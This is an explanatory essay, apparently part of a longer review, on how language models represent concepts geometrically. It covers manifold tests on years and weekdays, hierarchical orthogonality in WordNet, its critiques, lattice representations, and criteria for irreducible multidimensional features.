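Modell and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small represents years in order, using activations from layer 7. They used an earlier procedure, based on a sparse autoencoder, to isolate the part of each activation that concerns twentieth-century years, then scaled the results to length one. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route along these links from the average position of 1900 to each later year. If the years form a curve, this route should get longer with every year.

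The route got longer as the year increased, almost without exception. The Spearman rank correlation between the year and the length of the route was above 0.99, and the Kendall rank correlation was 0.97. Ties aside, a Kendall correlation of 0.97 means that about 98.5% of pairs are in the right order. The test would have failed if the years had formed a closed loop, because 1999 would have been close to 1900, or if they had been jumbled.

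The test is weaker evidence that the curve is unbroken. Ten was the smallest number of neighbours that connected all the points, so the method guaranteed connectedness instead of testing it. A broad ribbon with time running along its length would also have scored well. The test also doesn't depend on how the years are spaced. Modell and colleagues considered a logarithmic scale on which recent years are further apart, and the rank correlations are identical because the two scales are homeomorphic.

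The vectors for dates and colours come from text-embedding-large-3, an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. They are the model's final output rather than activations from an internal layer, but the same theory applies to them. The inputs for dates were "1st January", "2nd January" and so on. In the first three principal components, the dates and the colours each lie roughly on a loop, with the colours in the order of the standard colour wheel (red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange). The lengths of the shortest routes through neighbouring points also matched distances round a circle well for dates, and less well for colours.

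The colour loop also depends on which colours were included. The researchers took colour names from a large online survey and removed those with low saturation or high brightness, along with some outliers. Low-saturation colours are the greys and near-greys, which usually fill the middle of a colour wheel. Removing them leaves a value space close to a circle of hues, for which the theory predicts a loop. If they had been kept, the space would be closer to a solid disc, which has no hole. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that colours in Llama-3.1-8B lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running round it and lightness as another dimension. A complete bowl has no hole either. The two results are compatible, but colours form a loop only for a particular selection of colours.

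In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) gave language models short passages in which three people each did something on a different date, then asked a question such as who did it first or whose date fell in spring. They tested seven proposed metrics, including a line, a circle and a set of equally distant clusters, but not a tree. For each metric, they looked for a linear projection of the activations at the end of the prompt into three dimensions, where the distances would match the metric. They then compared the errors on held-out prompts.

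A circle fitted best when the question was about order, and clusters fitted best when it was about seasons. The last day of winter and the first day of spring are neighbours as dates, but they belong to different clusters. If the value space is the calendar, the clusters break the continuous correspondence hypothesis because the activations jump between these neighbouring dates. The hypothesis holds easily if the value space is the four seasons, for the same reason as with the weekdays. So researchers can test the hypothesis only after they say which values the activations are supposed to represent, and these values can change with the question even when the dates in the text stay the same.

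Tiblias and colleagues also found that competing metrics often fitted about equally well. They had to repeat the comparison over many resampled versions of the data before one metric fitted clearly best on each task. One explanation they offer is that a model holds several valid arrangements at once and uses different ones for different tasks. Metric spaces can describe this only if we drop the assumption that each concept has one feature with one metric.

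### Dropping the distances, or the values

In later work on the same subject, the distance has gone from the definition. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, defines a concept as a topological space to which people can attach some meaning, and keeps the requirement of a continuous, one-to-one map. Compactness is now one of the "mild conditions" under which the map preserves topology. The formula for an activation is also simpler:

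$$x = \phi_1(z_1)+\dots+\phi_m(z_m)+\eta(\xi),$$

where $\eta(\xi)$ stands for everything the chosen concepts leave out.

This formula doesn't include a strength for each concept, so every concept has a value in every input. A concept that is only present or absent becomes a space with two points, whereas the earlier definition gives it one point and a strength. The formula therefore suits time and place, Modell's examples, better than it suits a topic that a text can touch on lightly. The loss is greater for weekdays, because the four candidate structures are identical as topological spaces.

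Modell applied the new definition to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. He used splines to fit a curve to the release dates and a sheet to the map coordinates. Both bend through more dimensions than their topology requires. Splines are smooth by construction, so the fit could not have revealed a break in the curve. Linear functions of activations not used in the fitting predicted where a song or place should lie on the fitted shape, which is the evidence that the shapes are real.

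Bhalla and colleagues remove the values as well. In their *additive mixture of manifolds*, an activation is

$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),\qquad m_i\in\mathcal{M}_i,$$

where each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a smooth, compact shape in activation space, $f_i$ places it there, and $S$ is a small selection of the available shapes. The sum looks much like the earlier ones, but $m_i$ is a point on a shape made of vectors, not a day or a colour. The shape has coordinates of its own, and the definition doesn't require them to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

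Bhalla and colleagues' definition makes discovery easier because it doesn't require a meaning to be specified in advance. They can look for groups of autoencoder latents that together cover a shape, then work out what the shape means. One shape they found this way appears to encode how uncertain a measurement is in scientific text. Modell and colleagues must propose a metric space before testing it, which they list as a limitation of their approach and which is hard for something like emotion. The drawback of Bhalla and colleagues' definition is that it makes no claim about meaning that could turn out to be false. Weekday vectors arranged round a ring in a scrambled order would satisfy it as well as weekday vectors in calendar order.

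The two definitions also treat strength differently, which can change the topology. Suppose the unit vectors for the weekday feature form a full circle in a plane, and the strength varies between 0 and 2. Modell and colleagues divide by the strength and get a loop. In the formula used by Bhalla and colleagues, each term has to include its strength, so the shape is a filled disc of radius 2, without a hole. Bhalla and colleagues describe the atomic account as the special case where every shape is a ray and strength is the position along it. Strictly, this case needs an upper limit on strength, because a ray has no end and so isn't compact.

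Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks satisfy their model, which they set up to have a precise case to analyse. In a footnote, they describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope". They use it for the curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations seem to lie, and leave open whether these meet the mathematical definition. That definition requires the neighbourhood of every point to look like a piece of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A curve that forks does not meet this requirement at the fork, but a metric space can have any number of forks.

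## How are hierarchical concepts represented?

Concepts such as *organism*, *animal* and *mammal* form a tree, and Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give an account of how language models arrange its nodes. They derive the angles between vectors from how the output should change when someone steers the model towards a concept such as *animal*, rather than starting from distances.

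### From a direction to a vector

The account concerns the very end of a language model, where the final activation becomes a prediction. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the final activation for a text $x$. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has an *unembedding vector* $\gamma(y)$, a fixed list of weights, and the probability that $y$ comes next is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}.$$

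Only the dot products affect the prediction. We could stretch the unembedding vectors along some direction, shrink the activations to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The angles between unembedding vectors would change, though, so a claim that two of them are orthogonal means nothing until someone fixes the stretching. Park and colleagues fix it so that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to, have orthogonal directions. They call this choice the *causal inner product*, and estimate it by *whitening*:

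$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big).$$

Whitening shifts the token vectors so that their mean is at the origin and rescales the space so that they vary equally in every direction. A matching change to the activations leaves the model's predictions unchanged and puts activations and tokens in the same space.

The attribute *animal* belongs to some tokens and not to others. Adding its direction to the activation should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of French against English or of a mammal against a bird. Park and colleagues add the mammal–bird condition because a direction that raised the odds of mammals against birds would be a mixture of *animal* and *mammal*.

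This condition is what gives the concept a length. If $u$ is the unit vector for *animal*, adding $\alpha u$ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by

$$\alpha\, u\cdot\big(g(\text{dog}) - g(\text{cat})\big).$$

For the change to be zero, "dog", "cat" and all other animal words must have the same dot product $b$ with $u$. All non-animal words also share a dot product with $u$, which a suitable choice of origin makes zero. The vector for *animal* is then $v_{\text{animal}} = b\,u$, which gives both a direction and how far the animal words lie along it. Park and colleagues expect this to hold only approximately in trained models, with dot products scattered around $b$ for animal words and 0 for other words, and a spread that is small compared to $b$.

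### Right angles and simplices

Mammal words and bird words are all animal words, so they have the same dot product with $u$, and the typical difference between a bird word and a mammal word has no component along $u$. Under the causal inner product, this difference between words is also the change of activation that turns mammals into birds. So the step from *mammal* to *bird* is orthogonal to *animal*. The same holds for a child's difference from its parent:

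$$v_{\text{animal}}\cdot\big(v_{\text{mammal}} - v_{\text{animal}}\big) = 0.$$

Park and colleagues call this *hierarchical orthogonality*. They also prove that successive steps down the tree are orthogonal, such as the step from *organism* to *animal* and the step from *animal* to *mammal*. Their theorem also shows that the step from *organism* to *animal* is orthogonal to the step from *animal* straight to *dog*. Subtracting the first result from the second shows that the step from *organism* to *animal* is orthogonal to the step from *mammal* to *dog*. In general, all the steps on one path from root to leaf are orthogonal to each other. The theorem doesn't cover two steps from the same parent, such as *animal* to *mammal* and *animal* to *bird*.

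Vectors get longer further down the tree, by the Pythagorean theorem. If *animal* has length 1 and every step has length 1, *mammal* has length $\sqrt2$ and *dog* has length $\sqrt3$. In the formula of Modell and colleagues, the length of a feature's contribution was its strength, but here length also depends on how specific the concept is.

The vectors for sibling categories form a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. According to the poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, this holds if suitable contexts can make the model assign any mixture of probabilities to the categories. A mixture of *mammal*, *bird* and *fish* takes two numbers to specify, since the three probabilities sum to one. If the three vectors lay on one line, the log-odds of *bird* against *mammal* and of *fish* against *mammal*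 would have to change in a fixed proportion, so the model could not produce most mixtures. Three categories therefore need a triangle, and $k$ categories need a simplex with $k-1$ dimensions. The sides of the simplex may differ in length.

### From angles to tree distance

Suppose, more strongly than the theorem, that all steps in the tree are orthogonal, including those in different branches. Write $s_c$ for the step that leads from its parent to the node $c$. To get from one node to another we go up some steps and down others, so the difference between their vectors is a sum of steps with plus and minus signs. When we square its length, all the products between different steps vanish:

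$$\|v_a - v_b\|^2 = \sum_{c\ \text{on the path from } a \text{ to } b} \|s_c\|^2.$$

The squared distance between two concepts is the sum of the squared branch lengths along the path between them. If every branch has length one, the squared distance between *dog* and *cat*, both under *mammal*, is $\|s_{\text{dog}} - s_{\text{cat}}\|^2 = 1 + 1 = 2$. The squared distance between *dog* and *bird*, with *mammal* and *bird* under *animal*, is $\|s_{\text{dog}} + s_{\text{mammal}} - s_{\text{bird}}\|^2 = 3$.

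The distance itself grows as the square root of the number of branches. No arrangement of points in ordinary space could make the two proportional when three or more branches meet at one concept. Suppose *dog*, *cat* and *horse* were each one unit from *mammal* and two units from each other. Then *cat* and *horse* would both have to lie directly opposite *dog*, with *mammal* halfway between, which would put them in the same place. For the days of the week, in a tree with a working week and a weekend, Monday was twice as far from Sunday as from Friday. With orthogonal steps the ratio falls to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, which would be hard to tell from the 1.5 expected if the days lay on a line.

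These numbers can change when sibling concepts form a regular simplex. Orthogonal steps of equal length from a parent end at the corners of a regular simplex, but so do steps from a parent at its centre, so finding a simplex doesn't determine the angle between the steps. If the parent is at the centre, the steps to its $k$ children have a pairwise cosine of $-1/(k-1)$, and for unit steps the squared distance between two siblings rises from 2 to $2k/(k-1)$. The table also uses unit steps and gives squared distances, assuming that steps from different parents remain orthogonal.

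| Pair | Branches | All steps orthogonal | Parent at centre of 2 children | Parent at centre of 4 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal–dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–cat | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| mammal–bird | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.67 |
| dog–bird | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.67 |

The correction increases the distance between concepts on different branches but not between a concept and its ancestors. It is small when there are many siblings, but with only two, it makes the squared distance between *dog* and *cat* twice that between *dog* and *animal*.

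Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, calculate how much room such a tree needs. If it has $L$ levels below the root and every internal node has $b$ children, the number of dimensions must satisfy

$$d \ge L + b - 1.$$

The number of constraints grows with depth. For the children of the deepest parents, orthogonality to their ancestors uses up $L$ dimensions, and arranging $b$ siblings in a regular simplex takes another $b-1$. WordNet, a large database of English words arranged from general to specific, has $L = 14$ levels and at most $b = 25$ children per node in the version they use. It would therefore need only 38 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 in CLIP, the image model they study.

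The bound is low because each step must be orthogonal only to what lies above it, whereas the sum rule for distances needs a separate dimension for every branch. One of Nguyen and colleagues' synthetic trees has seven levels and three children per node, for a total of 3,280 nodes. The bound for this tree is 9 dimensions, but exact tree distances would take 3,279, more than the 2,048 dimensions of the language model Gemma-2B. A model of that size could represent the distances in such a large tree only approximately, using nearly orthogonal steps, as in superposition.

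### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested their account on WordNet, which groups words into sets of synonyms called *synsets*. They treated each synset as an attribute, which a word has if it belongs to that synset or any synset below it. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They then estimated a vector for each synset from 70% of its words, by looking for a direction along which those words cluster together, apart from the rest of the vocabulary.

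If the vector $v$ has the right direction and length, $g(y)\cdot v/\|v\|^2$ should be 1 for words with the attribute and 0 for others. For most noun synsets, this value averaged close to 1 on the 30% of words held out and close to 0 on random words. Shuffling the assignment of vectors to words lowered the held-out average to about 0. The cosine between a child's step and its parent's vector was close to 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

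In an intervention, adding the difference between two parent categories' vectors to the final activation shifted the odds between words from those two categories, but left the odds between words from two child categories almost unchanged. No layer comes after the final activation, so the change in log-odds is just the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two unembedding vectors. The intervention therefore measures the same orthogonality in different units, and gives little evidence about how the model computes.

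None of this tests the sum rule for distances. Slides for the paper by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) come closer by showing the cosine similarities between concept vectors next to the shortest-path distances in WordNet. But even if the two matched closely, that would not show whether squared lengths add up along the path.

### Would random vectors pass?

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the orthogonality and the simplices arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces, and that random data give similar results. A short calculation shows why their argument is plausible.

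After whitening, two tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.02. Treat them as exactly orthogonal, with length one, and let a concept's vector be the average of its words, which is simpler than the method Park and colleagues used. Suppose the parent has $n$ words with average $p$, and the child has $m$ of those words with average $c$. The two averages share $m$ words, so $p\cdot c = m/(mn) = 1/n$. The squared length of $p$ is also $1/n$. Therefore

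$$p\cdot(c-p) = \frac1n - \frac1n = 0.$$

The meaning of the words plays no part in this. Any set of words is hierarchically orthogonal to any larger set that contains it.

Park, the paper's first author, replied to the critics, apparently to an earlier post of theirs, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One of their plots seemed to show that *sadness* is orthogonal to its difference from *joy*, although neither is a kind of the other. Park pointed out that they had never estimated the vector for *joy*. When he did so with their own word lists, the cosine was 0.68, far from orthogonal. (Two unrelated orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71.)

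He also described new baselines, in which pairing each child with a random parent gave cosines away from zero, so high dimensions alone don't produce the effect. But this doesn't answer the set-inclusion problem, because a random parent rarely contains the child's words. In the calculation above, two unrelated sets of the same size would give a cosine of −0.71.

Shuffling the words is a better control, because it keeps each child's words included in its parent's but destroys the meaning. For example, *dog, sandwich, running* might become a "child" of *dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond*. Park found that these nonsense hierarchies are orthogonal too, which supports much of the criticism. He then broke the inclusion by splitting the training data used to estimate the vectors, and only the real hierarchy remained orthogonal.

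The last control is the important one. A parent vector estimated from some animal words also fits animal words that weren't used to estimate it, because animal words resemble each other. Golechha and colleagues nevertheless kept the word "trivially" in their April 2025 version. Their case is stronger for the simplices, because a handful of random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost always forms a simplex, so finding one is not evidence about meaning. Park mainly replies that the paper's contribution was to give the vectors a length, from which the polytopes follow. He adds that words should in theory sit at the corners but in practice scatter a little around them.

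A similar problem affects the evidence from images. Nguyen and colleagues found that in CLIP, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's vector is close to orthogonal to the parent's vector, and much less so for random pairings. But they defined each parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors. The differences for each parent therefore sum to zero, and their dot products with the parent's vector average exactly zero for any set of images. Only the small size of the individual cosines is evidence, and random pairings are the wrong comparison for it.

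### Trees from word counts

Two derivations of the geometry could explain why the real hierarchy passes a control that nonsense fails. Park and colleagues derive it from what a good steering vector should do. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives nearly the same geometry from how often words appear near one another.

Their theory is about word2vec, an older method that gives every word one vector. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ within a few words of each other. The dot products between word2vec vectors approximate

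$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is zero if two words meet as often as chance predicts and positive if they meet more often. Nava and Wyart found that the average of $M_{ij}$ falls roughly exponentially with the number of branches between the words in WordNet. For a small tree of organisms they use the curve $f(t) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235t}$, where $t$ is the tree distance.

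The tree has *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* at the bottom. The seven-by-seven table of values of $f$ determines the principal components (computed here without first subtracting the average vector). The largest has size 3.47 and the same sign for all seven words. The next has size 2.71 and gives plants one sign and animals the other. The next two both have size 1.80 and separate *bird* from *fish* and *flower* from *tree*. The split between plants and animals comes before these finer splits because six words contribute to it, while only two contribute to the split between *bird* and *fish*. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in any full binary tree, provided that co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. Two splits at the same level have components of equal size, so PCA may return any mixture of them.

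Orthogonality is only approximate in this theory, even without noise. If we take the average of *animal*, *bird* and *fish* as the concept *animal*, the cosine between that average and its difference from *bird* is −0.04. If we use the vector of the word "animal" instead, the cosine is −0.60, so near-orthogonality holds for averages over a subtree but not for the words that name its nodes. Distances between words also depart from the sum rule. The squared distance is $2\big(f(0)-f(t)\big)$, which is 2.79 for one branch, 3.60 for two and 3.91 for four, so beyond close relatives, all words are nearly the same distance apart.

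To test the order of the splits, Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They measured how closely the space spanned by the leading components of the real vectors matched the space spanned by the predicted ones. The match was much closer than for shuffled words, both in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. They then repeated Park and colleagues' child–parent test on vectors built only from the fitted curve, and again got cosines near zero.

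The counts are enough to produce near-orthogonality, so it is not by itself evidence that training shaped the vectors to make steering clean. A model could still use this geometry once it exists. The theory doesn't cover how transformers learn or ambiguous words, which a language model has to resolve from context.

Both groups studied the output vocabulary, where every token has one fixed vector. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) note that this excludes multi-token names such as Babe Ruth, even though "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player" just as "dog" falls under "mammal". They instead studied intermediate layers, where a linear transformation can predict the representation of a more general concept from that of a more specific one. This shows that the hierarchy can be recovered from activations, but it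 doesn't require any two steps in the hierarchy to be orthogonal.

### Concepts with several parents

WordNet isn't a tree, because a synset can have more than one parent. To get a tree, Nava and Wyart kept only the parent that gives each word the longest path from the root. Nguyen and colleagues accept any valid path as correct, but neither solution represents a dog as both a mammal and a pet.

The orthogonality theorem can still hold when a concept has two parents, since it requires only that one set of words contains another. Suppose *mammal* is one step from *animal*, *pet* is a step of the same length at right angles, and *dog* is at the sum of the two steps. The four concepts then form the corners of a square, and the difference between *dog* and each parent is orthogonal to the difference between that parent and *animal*. But the square is not a tree, because it has two equally short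 routes from *animal* to *dog* along its sides, and a tree allows only one.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) replaces the tree with a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most specific concept above them both and a most general concept below them both. The construction comes from formal concept analysis, which starts from a table of objects and their attributes.

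| | has fur | has feathers | is a pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | yes | no | yes |
| wolf | yes | no | no |
| parrot | no | yes | yes |
| eagle | no | yes | no |

A concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. In this table, *furry* covers the dog and the wolf, and *pet* covers the dog and the parrot. Their *meet*, the most general concept below both, has both attributes and covers only the dog. The *join* of dog and parrot, the most specific concept above both, is *pet*.

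To find this structure in a model, Xiong gives each attribute $m$ a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$. An object with vector $v$ has the attribute if

$$v\cdot d_m \ge \tau_m,$$

which places it on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding attributes shrinks the region, so *dog* can lie inside *furry* and inside *pet* without either containing the other.

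Xiong proves that such directions always induce a lattice. But the proof works for any table of yes-or-no values, including one made with random directions, so finding a lattice is not evidence about language models. A lattice can be evidence if it matches one that people would recognise. Xiong tested for such a match on animals, plants, food, events and cognition. The hierarchy came from WordNet, and GPT-4o proposed and assigned attributes such as "lays eggs". The object vectors came from the last layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

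The directions recovered the attributes with F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 70 to 83 out of 100, compared with 45 to 50 for random directions. One language model supplied the labels, so part of the agreement may reflect associations that language models share. Predicting which concepts fall under which others was harder, with scores from 57 to 77. For plants in Mistral-7B, a simple baseline built on averages scored 60.5, against 57.1 for Xiong's method, although he describes his method as ahead in every domain.

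The evidence for meets is weaker. By definition, a meet has the attributes of both concepts, so its score on each attribute should be the larger of the two concepts' scores. Xiong's formula takes the smaller score, which keeps only the attributes the concepts share and so describes a join. The same problem seems to appear in his examples, where the top results for the meet of *horse* and *zebra* include *pony*, *stallion* and *foal*, which are horses but not zebras.

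Even with better operations, the lattice has no metric unless we add one, because containment establishes only that *dog* falls under *mammal*, not how far apart they are. The lattice also brings back the atomic account at the level of attributes, since each attribute is a single direction with a threshold and *dog* is a region defined by several of them.

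## When does a feature need more than one dimension?

Several attribute directions together define a region like Xiong's *dog*. Such a region could be one feature with several dimensions, or several one-dimensional features that occur in the same animal. Counting dimensions can't distinguish these cases, because any two directions span a plane even if they are unrelated. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a criterion that can. Smith cited this paper, under its later title, against the strong feature hypothesis.

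### Splitting a cloud of vectors

Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function $f$ that maps each input in which the feature is active to a list of $d_f$ numbers. This list corresponds to the vector $\rho_f(x)\,\phi_f(z_f(x))$ in Modell and colleagues' formula, written in the coordinates of its own subspace. Applying $f$ to a large body of text gives a set of points in $d_f$ dimensions, and the criterion depends only on how those points are distributed.

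The cloud is *reducible* if we can rotate and shift the coordinates so that they fall into two blocks, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy one of two conditions. The first is that the cloud is *separable*:

$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b).$$

Knowing one block then gives no information about the other. The second is that the cloud is a *mixture*:

$$p(a,b)=w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b)+(1-w)\,p_2(a,b),\qquad 0<w<1.$$

Here $\delta(b)$ puts all its probability at $b=0$, so a fraction $w$ of the points lies exactly on a line, plane or other flat, and the rest lies off it. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no combination of rotation and shift meets either condition, and they count only irreducible features as truly multi-dimensional.

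Dog breeds are the paper's example of a mixture. Suppose three breeds are equally common, with *beagle* at $(1,0,0)$, *poodle* at $(0,1,0)$ and *terrier* at $(0,0,1)$. The third coordinate is zero for two thirds of the points, so $w=2/3$. Those points lie in a plane, where *beagle* and *poodle* split in the same way. The result is three one-dimensional features, one per breed, as in the atomic account.

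Latitude and longitude never split like this, because every place has both. But if they are independent across places, the cloud of points is separable and the map counts as two features. Modell instead fitted a single two-dimensional surface to places in the United States.

A uniform circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are $x=\cos\theta$ and $y=\sin\theta$, with every angle equally likely. The average of $xy$ is zero, so the coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent. When $x=1$, $y$ must be 0, and when $x=0$, $y$ must be 1 or −1. Rotation doesn't make them independent, because a rotated uniform circle is the same circle. The circle isn't a mixture either, since a line meets it in at most two points, which together have probability zero.

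The criterion depends on the texts as well as on the network. Places spread evenly across Colorado, which is nearly a rectangle of latitude and longitude, form a separable cloud, but places spread evenly within fifty miles of Denver form a disc, which is irreducible. The network could represent every place the same way in both samples.

### Seven exact points

Engels and colleagues' plots show the days of the week at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them, and Gupta and colleagues find seven separate clusters in ordinary text too. If each cluster were a single point, the strict definition would, oddly, make the heptagon reducible. Assuming the days are equally common, a line through Monday and Tuesday would contain two sevenths of the cloud and miss the other five days, so the heptagon would be a mixture with $w=2/7$. The same argument works for any finite set of points that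 needs two or more dimensions, so the strict definition can't distinguish a perfect ring of days from seven unrelated items.

Adding a little noise reverses the answer. Once each day is a small cloud of points instead of a single point, no line contains a positive fraction of the data, so the heptagon becomes irreducible. Unfortunately, the three dog breeds become irreducible too. Exact independence is just as fragile, since measured coordinates would never satisfy it perfectly. Engels and colleagues therefore replace the two conditions with measures of how nearly each one holds.

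The *separability index* is

$$S(f)=\min I(a;b),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one block reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. The name is confusing, because a low index means that the cloud is more separable. The *$\epsilon$-mixture index* is

$$M_\epsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\ \mathbb{P}\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f+c)^2]}\Big).$$

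The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin slab, which in two dimensions is a strip. The parameter $\epsilon$ sets how thin the strip is relative to the typical distance of points from its centre line. A high mixture index means the cloud is more of a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

Engels and colleagues compute both measures in two dimensions. For separability, they centre and rescale the points, try 1,000 rotation angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and keep the lowest mutual information. For the mixture index, they replace the strip's sharp edge with a gradual one so that gradient descent can move and turn the strip to contain as many points as possible. They then sharpen the edge over 10,000 steps.

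The table gives the exact values for four ideal clouds, with $\epsilon=0.1$ and no grid. The three breeds form a triangle, so we can treat them as lying in a plane.

| Cloud | Strict definition | Separability index | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform square | separable | 0 bits | 0.11 |
| Uniform circle | irreducible | infinite | 0.22 |
| Seven points on a circle | mixture | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |
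| Three dog breeds | mixture | 0.92 bits | 0.67 |

On the mixture index, the seven points are now much closer to the circle than to the dog breeds, as they should be. But no natural threshold separates reducible from irreducible features. In their synthetic examples, Engels and colleagues interpret 18% as "unlikely to be a mixture" and 26% as a likely one, so a perfect heptagon would wrongly be classed as a likely mixture.

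Strength causes a further problem, because it also affects the shape of the cloud. Suppose a feature's value is a uniformly distributed angle, and its strength is independent of the angle and follows a Rayleigh distribution. The cloud is then a round normal distribution, whose coordinates are independent, so the criterion classifies a circular feature as two one-dimensional ones. If we divide each point by its length, as Modell and colleagues do, we remove the strength and recover the circle. But this division turns *any* round normal cloud into a uniform circle, including one made of noise. To know whether the circle is real, we have to check whether the angle varies with something in the text.

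### Searching the dictionary

Engels and colleagues used the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder to find clouds worth testing. Two perpendicular latents could span a circular feature's plane, but the sparsity penalty discourages this for the same reason that it favours a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for *blue* and *square*. An autoencoder with enough latents should therefore place many of them around the circle, with neighbouring ones pointing in similar directions.

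The search groups latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. For each group, it runs activations through the autoencoder and keeps only that group's contribution to the reconstruction, ignoring inputs on which none of the group's latents fire. The researchers then inspect the resulting points with PCA or compute the two indices.

They first tried this on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. The latents lined up almost exactly with one plane or the other, and the clusters reproduced both circles. The test was easy because each data point lay on only one circle and the researchers told the clustering method to look for two groups.

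For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by eye. The most interesting clusters represented weekdays, months and twentieth-century years, each arranged in order around a circle. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to intensity, which set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was more like a cone.

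They then computed the two indices for all 1,000 clusters, averaging over the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. When they ranked the clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. When they instead ranked each cluster by its better position on the two single-index lists, weekdays came 8th, years 12th and months 105th. The researchers had already picked these clusters by eye, so the rankings mainly show that the indices match human judgement on three examples. Some high-ranking clusters are less obviously meaningful, including one for the word "such", possibly because mutual information estimated on a grid tends to be too high when a cluster has few data points.

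The two-dimensional test can also make a mixture look like a ring. Give each weekday its own axis in seven dimensions, and number the days from 0 to 6. If we project these seven perpendicular vectors onto a suitably chosen plane, day $k$ lands at

$$\sqrt{\tfrac27}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\Big),$$

which is a perfect heptagon in calendar order. Its mixture index is 0.29 in the plane but 0.86 in the full space, where a single slab contains six of the seven days. PCA would have no reason to choose this plane if the days really were unrelated, since they would vary equally in every direction that distinguishes them. Calendar order is thus evidence that neighbouring days have similar vectors, but it doesn't show that two dimensions are enough to describe them.

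The search found less in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents each on three layers. At layer 8, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They inspected roughly 2,000 and found the weekdays and the months again, but nothing else that was both interesting and clearly irreducible. The weekday ring also had a point for the weekend between Saturday and Sunday, and the month ring had points for seasons, with "winter" between December and January.

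Engels and colleagues are unsure why they found so few multidimensional features. There may not be many, or most may need more than two dimensions. They may also have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, or the clustering may have missed features. The last explanation has some support, since Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by which ones fire together works better than grouping them by cosine similarity.

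*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly looked for shared dimensions by clustering latents from the same two models. For each cluster of more than three latents, it counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance among their directions. The median ratio of latents to components was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. A cluster of equally dissimilar directions would have a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, because the components only have to capture 80% of the variance. The results are therefore suggestive evidence that latents share a smaller space in GPT-2, and weak evidence in Mistral.

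As the researchers acknowledge, both indices are purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that the network uses a cloud as a unit. In an appendix, they sketch a definition based on interventions. Under this definition, a subspace represents what matters for a task if patching it from another prompt always produces the other prompt's answer. The representation is multi-dimensional if the smallest such subspace has more than one dimension. They preferred the statistical definition because it doesn't require choosing a set of prompts, though they also ran patching experiments on weekday arithmetic.

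### Superposition with subspaces

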